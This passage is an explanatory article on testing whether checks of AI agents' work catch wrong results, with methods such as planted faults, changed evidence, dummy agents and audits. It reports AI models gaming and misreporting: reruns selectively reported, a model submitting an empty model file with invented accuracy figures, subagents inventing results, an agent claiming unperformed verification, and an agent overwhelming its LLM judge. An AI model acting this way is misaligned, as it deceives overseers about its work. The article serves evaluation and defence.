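A recent survey seems to show that checking AI output helps companies avoid fines. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) attributes the survey to *The state of AI in regulatory compliance: 2026 benchmark report* by Enhesa, a company that sells regulatory information and advice. Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, safety, law and sustainability at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of the teams that skipped verification entirely, 37 percent reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13 percent of the other teams.

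Catugal (2026) makes a second comparison in *Compliance teams risk fines when skipping AI checks*. Of the teams that rarely or never skipped expert review, 7 percent reported a fine, compared with 27 percent of all other teams and 21 percent overall. If the answers all come from the same question, about 91 teams skipped verification and 34 of them reported a fine, compared with 24 of the other 182. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

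A third factor could explain why teams that skip checks of AI output are fined more often than other teams. Suppose that 45 percent of heavily regulated companies and 5 percent of lightly regulated ones get fined, whether or not they check AI output. If heavily regulated companies make up 80 percent of the teams that skip checks and 20 percent of the rest, the fine rates are exactly 37 and 13 percent, even though checking has no effect. These assumptions are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. In the survey, 88 percent of respondents said that requirements changed again before they had finished implementing the previous change. That pressure may cause a team both to skip reviews and to miss deadlines.

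Another Enhesa result also suggests that the groups differ in more than one habit. Among teams that had entered sensitive material into personal AI tools, 82 percent reported a negative outcome from unverified or incorrect AI output, compared with 9 percent of teams that had entered none. Pasting a chemical formula into a personal chatbot can leak it, but doesn't obviously cause an incorrect filing or a failed audit. The teams that did it were probably also careless in other ways, used AI more, or were more willing to admit to problems.

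The wording of the question may also create part of the link. Catugal lists fines among the consequences of "unverified or incorrect AI output". If the group comparison uses that question, a team that verifies everything can report a fine only when its reviewers missed an error, while a team that verifies nothing can report one whether or not the output was incorrect. Respondents also reported their own fines, and Enhesa has a commercial interest in the value of expert review.

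A reviewer who corrects a filing before it goes out may still well prevent a fine, but the survey doesn't show how many fines reviews prevent. It also records only whether a review happened, so a hurried signature counts the same as a careful reading. The safeguards respondents wanted have a similar weakness. Source citations were critical to 91 percent of respondents, and 88 percent wanted a full audit trail, but the replies to the MHRA also had citations.

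### Two research papers that their graders rejected

An expert who examines an agent's finished work can judge the result more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this approach with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked original authors to grade what it wrote. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model has seen before. The papers' findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

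Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. The authors gave these scores:

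| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents in these runs broke rules as well as making substantive errors. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents were instructed to use a paid reviewing service, but only one did.

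The agents did follow the review and revision procedure thoroughly. Both could send drafts to AI reviewers, and one went through ten rounds, each ending in a "Weak Reject". The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not rethink the experiments. A check that counted review rounds would have passed this run. As Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well as the AI reviewers.

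The main agent's instructions also required it to double-check the work of its subagents (helpers to which it had delegated tasks). In five cases, a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent uncovered the problem every time. This step required comparing the subagents' claims with the underlying results, which counting review rounds does not.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data in the final papers. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Their main fault was poor judgement about what the evidence supported. One agent made a few unsuccessful attempts to find a useful signal inside the model, then concluded that none existed. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". A grounding check could confirm every number in that paper and still miss the faulty inference.

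Two graded papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from confident experts are hard to attribute to bad luck, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the same failures. The experiment didn't test whether a human researcher would have done better with the same six days.

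### Accurate numbers in a misleading report

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Epoch AI measured their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Counted generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, the part of the method that stayed within the task's scope achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

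The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

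A procedural check would have trouble catching an agent that reports only the best score from several training runs, because the runs took place and the score matches the logs. Readers need to know how many runs the agent tried before choosing one. A stricter procedure requiring every write-up to list all its runs would improve the substance of the report, provided a program compares the list with the logs.

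Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, which had probably been in its training data. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its account. It still fell short of the original.

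Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes the research less valuable. However, they tested only one invention, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment reported their failures honestly. An agent may be more likely to select its best runs when it has a fixed score to beat than when it has an open question, but the two experiments also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

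More recent models have also fallen short when experts judge their work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has an unusually good automatic check, because a program can run the code and test whether it works. SWE-bench Verified grades agents this way on real problems from open-source projects. An agent submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and succeeds if the change passes the problem's tests.

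METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed automated checks. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-generated contributions. According to LeadDev, the maintainers rejected between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

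Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had merged, as a baseline. In a hypothetical case where maintainers accept 70 percent of those changes and 35 percent of the agents' passing changes, the adjusted acceptance rate is 35 ÷ 70, or 50 percent. METR's finding of roughly half includes an adjustment of this kind.

This share includes more than false passes. daily.dev's summary of the study lists three reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure of the main function. The last two are wrong results that the tests missed. Poor code quality often means that the change works but ignores the project's conventions, which makes it closer to a correct but non-compliant run. METR (2025) had already named formatting and general code quality among the problems with agents' code and warned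 that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do in practice. Conventions help the people who have to read and change the code for years afterwards.

The agents in the 2026 review dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure may not hold for current models. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected usually learns why and can submit a better version. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

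## Tests that detect correct procedure with wrong substance

The maintainers in METR's study found faults in code that had passed every automatic test, but few developers can have an expert read each run. It is cheaper to test the check itself by giving it runs with known faults and counting how many it passes.

### Planting faults in good runs

A developer can plant faults in five steps:

1. List the steps that the procedure requires for a particular request.
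2. Take a run that a person has confirmed as correct.
3. Copy it and introduce exactly one fault, such as deleting the eligibility check.
4. Run the check on both versions.
5. Count the faulty copies it passes and the good originals it rejects.

Singh and colleagues did this for ten written procedures, which they call contracts, from fields such as customer service and dangerous goods. They used 20 requests for each contract, which gave 200 clean runs. They then made six faulty copies of each run, bringing the total to 1,400 cases.

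Four language models then judged whether each case was clean or faulty. On average, judges that saw only the final output were right in 49.5 percent of cases, and judges that also saw the trace were right in 57.0 percent. These averages include the clean runs, which the judges nearly always recognised as clean. The output-only judges caught about 42 percent of the planted faults, and the trace-reading judges caught about 51 percent.

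The best trace-reading judge, GPT-5.4, raised no false alarms but missed 29.0 percent of the faults. Nearly all of its misses were of two kinds:

| Planted fault | Missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Required step left out | 150 |
| Two steps swapped | 186 |
| Unneeded action added | 7 |
| Wrong branch of the procedure | 0 |
| General rule broken, such as privacy | 0 |
| Required output format broken | 5 |

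The judges failed only partly because they had to guess which obligations applied. When GPT-4o received the required steps and their order, its share of correct verdicts rose from 50.6 to 67.6 percent. GPT-5.4 received the same information but still missed 157 omissions and 185 swaps because it didn't carefully compare the run with the list.

ContractEval uses a program for that comparison, matching a graph of the required steps against a graph of the observed ones. With audited graphs, it caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This result was almost guaranteed, because the observed graph came from the same records in which the researchers had planted the fault. Singh and colleagues present it as a test of whether their scores respond correctly, not as an estimate of performance in use.

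In practice, a language model has to extract the observed steps from the trace. With extracted graphs, the method still missed no faults. It flagged no clean runs with GPT-4o, but it flagged 10 percent of them with Qwen3-32B, 12.5 percent with GPT-5.4 and 39.5 percent with the small Qwen2.5-7B. False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 refunds have a procedural fault, a method that catches every fault but has a 12.5 percent false alarm rate flags those 50 and about 119 clean ones.

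That experiment still used an audited graph of required steps, and building the graph is harder to automate. When the models had to build one from a full written procedure, the best recovered only 55 percent of the graph's elements. For now, a person has to write the graph or at least check it.

### Corrupting the result instead

The faults used in ContractEval are all breaches of procedure, although a wrong branch can also change the answer. A check could catch all of them and still pass the agent that took all five steps but refunded $80 instead of $72. A test for that kind of error leaves the steps unchanged and makes the result wrong.

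At the refund desk, the developer takes a clean run and changes $72 to $80 in the payment call, the receipt and the message to the customer. The eligibility result stays at $72 because it is the evidence that the payment is wrong. The altered amounts have to agree with one another, or a judge could spot the mismatch between them. The amounts in Mohammadi's planted errors didn't agree.

Other versions might pay the right sum for the wrong order, or give the customer a payment date that differs from the one the tool returned. A protocol check passes all of these by design, so the developer learns nothing from running it on them. The test is more useful for LLM judges and final-state checks, because it's harder to predict which errors they catch.

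Some of the changes should be harmless, such as rewording a confirmation or reversing the order of two independent lookups. A check that rejects those is too strict. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, tests its own verifier on known-correct actions altered in ways that should either keep them valid or make them invalid.

Planted errors cover only the faults the developer thought of. When the Gaia2 team used an early version of its verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and led it to pass incorrect runs. The team fixed this by adding a style check, but nobody would have thought to plant this kind of error in advance.

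### Judges that lean towards passing

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well LLM judges catch real agent failures. The judges examined about 1,300 runs by agents using websites and desktop software. The benchmarks' own scripts, after some corrections, supplied the reference verdicts.

The judges tended to approve flawed runs, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Their summary gives failure detection rates as low as 50 percent, but the detailed results go lower. These are the figures for five of the judges, in percent, with and without the proposed remedy:

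| Judge | Failures caught | With remedy | Successes accepted | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34 | 51 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

The judges' reasoning often justified the flawed run. In one case, the judge accepted the agent's answer even though nothing in the run supported it.

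Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve this. On failed runs in the web benchmark, a single verdict was right 48 percent of the time. If nine independent verdicts each had that chance, the majority would be right only about 45 percent of the time. In the experiments, majority voting changed failure detection by one percentage point, up on one benchmark and down on the other. Adding a third label, "partial success", which counts as a failure, helped more, raising detection on the web benchmark from 36 to 47 percent.

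The remedy uses two prompts. In the first, the judge receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would involve. In the second, it receives the whole run and its own description, and gives a verdict. The method probably helps because the agent's behaviour can't influence the description.

The remedy also makes judges stricter about procedure. In one kind of task, the agent has to buy the cheapest product of some type. One agent bought the first search result, and both the benchmark's script and the plain judge passed the run. With the remedy, the judge rejected it because the agent had never confirmed that the product was the cheapest. By the benchmark's standard, this was a correct but non-compliant run. A developer who uses the remedy to find wrong results will therefore also get some flags for skipped steps, and should separate the two kinds of flags.

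### Scoring process and outcome separately

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that reports two verdicts. Their Universal Verifier examines agents that operate websites, in five main steps:

1. A language model writes scoring criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
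3. A model scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores point to claims that the agent may have invented.
4. A further pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. The verifier gives a process score from 0 to 1, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

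The first step resembles the remedy for agreement bias. In earlier versions, one prompt both wrote and applied the criteria, and the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.

The process score doesn't penalise obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5 percent of runs and on outcome in 39.9 percent. At least 23.6 percent of its runs had acceptable process and a failed outcome, but an unknown share of those failed because of login walls or sold-out products, not mistakes like the $80 refund.

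One recorded run is much closer to the overpaying agent. The agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car when a cheaper one was still visible in the results. A human annotator trusted the run at first, then changed the verdict after reading the verifier's reasons. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

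Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs:

| | 140 runs, in-house labels | 106 runs, outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the verifier passed | 1% | 8% |
| Successful runs that it rejected | 32% | 31% |
| Passed runs that had failed (estimate) | about 1% | 35–40% |

The last row is the false pass rate, which the paper doesn't report but which can be estimated from its other figures. The rate differs so much between the two sets largely because more than half of the runs in the first set succeeded, compared with about one in six in the second. When few runs succeed, wrongly passing even a small share of the failures can account for a large share of all passes. Rosset and colleagues describe their false positive rate as near zero, which is fair for the first row but would mislead someone deciding how far to trust a pass.

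Two older verifiers did worse, passing between 22 and 60 percent of failed runs. Giving them the Universal Verifier's newer model made them stricter in general. One of them then passed only 7 percent of the failed runs in the in-house set, but it also rejected 57 percent of the successful ones.

The human labels are uncertain too. The outside annotators agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the verifier. After reading the verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6 percent of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights, as with the Porsche, but people may also defer to a confident explanation.

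This thoroughness requires a lot of computation. One typical run, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 model calls. A recording can also omit part of what happened. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes newer verifiers that continue from where the agent stopped and inspect the environment themselves. At the refund desk, such a verifier would open the payment record instead of relying on the confirmation page.

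### Changing the evidence

A judge can also compare an answer with its sources. *DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audits AI research tools by recording which sources each statement cites and which sources support it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across the tools. These percentages are approximate, because an LLM judge decided which sources supported each statement, and its labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels.

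Even an accurate citation doesn't show that the agent relied on the source. A tester can find out by changing the source, much as Proof-of-Use does during training:

1. Choose a run and one tool result that the answer should depend on.
2. Change the result, and work out the new right answer before running anything.
3. Restart the agent at the point where it receives the result, with simulated tools so that no real money moves.
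4. Repeat this several times with both the original and the changed result, since agents vary from run to run.
5. Compare the answers with the right answer for each version.

Suppose the shop's restocking fee is 10 percent of the price, and the eligibility tool deducts it. All three agents below call the tool. The first pays the figure it returns, the second pays the full price, and the third always deducts $8, because it remembers that fee from somewhere:

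| Change | Right refund | Uses the tool's figure | Pays full price | Deducts $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $72 | $72 | $80 | $72 |
| Fee rises to 20 percent | $64 | $64 | $80 | $72 |
| Price rises to $100 | $90 | $90 | $100 | $92 |
| Return deadline moves from day 30 to day 40 | $72 | $72 | $80 | $72 |

The third agent passes every ordinary check on the original run, including the outcome check, and only changing the evidence reveals the problem. When the price rises, the full-price agent's answer also changes, but it is based on the wrong fact. The tester therefore has to compare each answer with the correct one rather than only check whether it changed.

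In the last row, an unchanged answer is legitimate because the customer returned the headphones on day 10, within either deadline. A tester who expected every change to affect the answer would wrongly accuse the first agent of ignoring its tools. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule that the inputs used to test code must be able to affect the output. In its example, a function returns zero for every negative number, so a tester who tries only negative numbers learns nothing about it.

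An agent can also have good reason to keep its answer when the evidence is contradictory. If the tester changes the tool's figure to $64 but leaves the 10 percent fee in the written policy, a careful agent may notice the conflict and ask a colleague, or pay $72, so the tester has to change the fact everywhere the agent can see it.

Changed-evidence tests work for conduct as well as amounts, as in the experiments where Claude Mythos 5 was told its target was a real person. They need no trusted judge when the answer is an amount or an action. Their main weakness is coverage, because each test examines one fact in one run. An agent that depends on its tools can also still misread their output.

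### Agents that do nothing

Some tests need no language model. Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent reported for an agent built on GPT-4o. The airline tasks it passed were those that call for a refusal, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. It passed 6 percent of the retail tasks.

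A second dummy agent copied the whole database into its reply. It could pass another 2 percent of airline tasks and 3.6 percent of retail tasks, because those graders only checked whether the reply contained certain text. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an LLM judge accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A".

A developer can write several such agents in an afternoon. Besides the empty one and the one that copies everything, it's worth adding one that refuses every request. The most useful agent for testing correct procedure with wrong substance calls every required tool in the right order and then pays $1. Any run of this agent that passes is compliant but wrong, so no one has to grade it.

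A pass by a dummy agent doesn't always mean that the check is wrong. When a customer isn't entitled to a refund, leaving the database alone is the right action, though someone should also tell her why. But a combined score can hide how well an agent handles valid requests. If 20 of 100 requests call for a refusal and an agent passes 60 in total, it may have handled anywhere from 40 to 60 of the 80 valid requests correctly. The developer should therefore report the two groups separately.

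*Anchor* (2026), which grades agents in business software, deals with vacuous passes by marking each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. Only passes and fails count towards the score.

### Trap instructions

Dummy agents show only what a check would accept, while trap instructions measure whether a real model takes advantage of it. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A script that looks only for the brackets accepts the literal text `<<title>>`, even though the model has not written a title.

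To set such traps, the developer writes requests for which an empty answer would pass the usual check, and writes patterns that detect those empty answers. Guo and colleagues look for four kinds of empty answer: copied placeholders, dummy list entries, pointless repetition such as "p p p", and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap requests on which the model's reply matches at least one pattern.

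They used the traps to compare ways of training models to follow instructions. When the reward came only from scripts, the hack rate reached 65.74 percent. Their method adds a judge that checks only whether the reply fulfils the intent of the request. They report that this judge reduced the hack rate from 14.53 to 7.60 percent. A model trained without the judge still scored 90.0 percent on IFEval, so the benchmark did not reveal the problem.

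Guo and colleagues keep the traps out of the reward because a model trained on them would learn to avoid those particular patterns. The hack rate still counts only the listed patterns, so a model that wrote a real but irrelevant title would pass.

Testing an agent requires a different trap, such as a tool that returns nothing useful. At the refund desk, the eligibility tool could return a blank page, and any agent that then reports a completed check has made up the result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a case that arose without a trap. An agent fetched a web page to confirm a painting's place on a list but received only the introduction. It replied that the article stated the answer directly and added, "I've got everything verified now". The run got full credit. The paper treats this as skipped verification and probable fabrication, but not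 as proven reward hacking, because there is no evidence that the agent was trying to exploit a weakness in the grader.

### Recomputing the result out of sight

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it. A grader that the agent couldn't access recomputed the results, while rule-based checks searched the logs for cheating. Each run got separate scores for correctness and integrity, so a run could be correct and still count as cheating.

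In one task, the agent had to prepare data, train a model and report the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and worked out that the checker never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures, which passed every visible check but was caught by a hidden check that recomputed the accuracy.

Thaman classes this as sequence manipulation, which also includes skipping required verification and forging signs that a step is complete. Sequence manipulation made up 31 percent of the exploits. Overall exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, reaching 1.8 and 1.2 percent for the two Claude models. Newer models may behave differently, but the absence of exploits on easy tasks is evidently weak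 evidence that a model won't use them on hard ones.

Four changes to the environment together reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same:

| Change | Exploit rate when used alone |
|---|---|
| Grader outside the agent's reach, with strict parsing | 3.8% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Verification of each step, for example by recomputing it | 4.4% |
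| Random values that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |

The random values are related to the changed-evidence test. An agent that forges an earlier result can't guess the value that belongs in it.

Repairs of this kind need repeating because blocking one exploit can leave others open, as *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) notes. The paper found exploitable checks in roughly half of the environments in a widely used benchmark.

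### How many passed runs to audit

Thaman checked the cheating rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flags were mistaken, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. However, a sample of 50 is too small to rule out missed exploits among the other unflagged runs. If 5.8 percent of all unflagged runs contained an exploit, a random sample of 50 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time. The true exploit rate could then be nearly double the reported one.

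The same calculation applies to any check. The developer draws runs at random from those that passed, and an expert works out the right result for each without seeing the verdict. If a share p of the passed runs is wrong, the chance that n audits find no error is:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5 percent of passed runs wrong and 60 audits, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Sixty clean audits are therefore fairly good evidence that the false pass rate is below 5 percent. They say little about rarer errors:

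| Passed runs that are wrong | Chance that 60 audits find none | Audits needed to bring the chance below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

Audits that find errors still give only a rough estimate of the false pass rate. If they find six errors in 60 runs, the estimate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percent.

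The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every wrong result. If the auditor notices only 70 percent of them, a 5 percent error rate looks like 3.5 percent, and the chance of 60 clean audits rises to about 12 percent. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that human annotators for another benchmark had labelled as successes, and considered 8 of them failures. Some of that disagreement comes from different standards, so the auditor needs a written definition of the right result before starting.

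The sample also has to be random. Customers complain about refunds that are too small but rarely about an extra $8, so an audit of complaints would miss the overpaying agent. A shop that worries most about large refunds can audit those at a higher rate, as long as it calculates their error rate separately. The developer has to repeat the audit after changing the agent.

### Which test to use first

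Tests with dummy agents should come first, since they take almost no effort and need no labelled runs. Corrupted results come next, because twenty confirmed runs and a short script are enough to find out whether a check detects a wrong amount at all. If it doesn't, there is no point in paying experts to measure its false pass rate. Trap instructions belong at the same stage for anyone who trains a model on the check. Planted procedural faults take more work, because someone has to list the required steps, and they are worth it mainly where the steps are obligations in their own right.

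After that, the choice depends on when the developer can observe the truth:

| When the right result is known | On every run | On a sample |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the run ends, as with the refund amount | Outcome check on the final state | About 60 random audits of passed runs |
| Later, as when an impostor collects a refund | Protocol check now, comparison with later reports of fraud | Audits of the identity evidence |
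| Only through expert judgement, as with a research report | Judge that writes its criteria first | Changed-evidence tests, then expert audits |

In the first row, a changed-evidence test is optional and finds agents that are right by luck. In the last row, it comes before the expert audits, because a tester can often say how a conclusion should change when a key result is reversed, even if nobody can say whether the original conclusion is true. An agent that reaches the same conclusion either way fails without an expert having to read the report.
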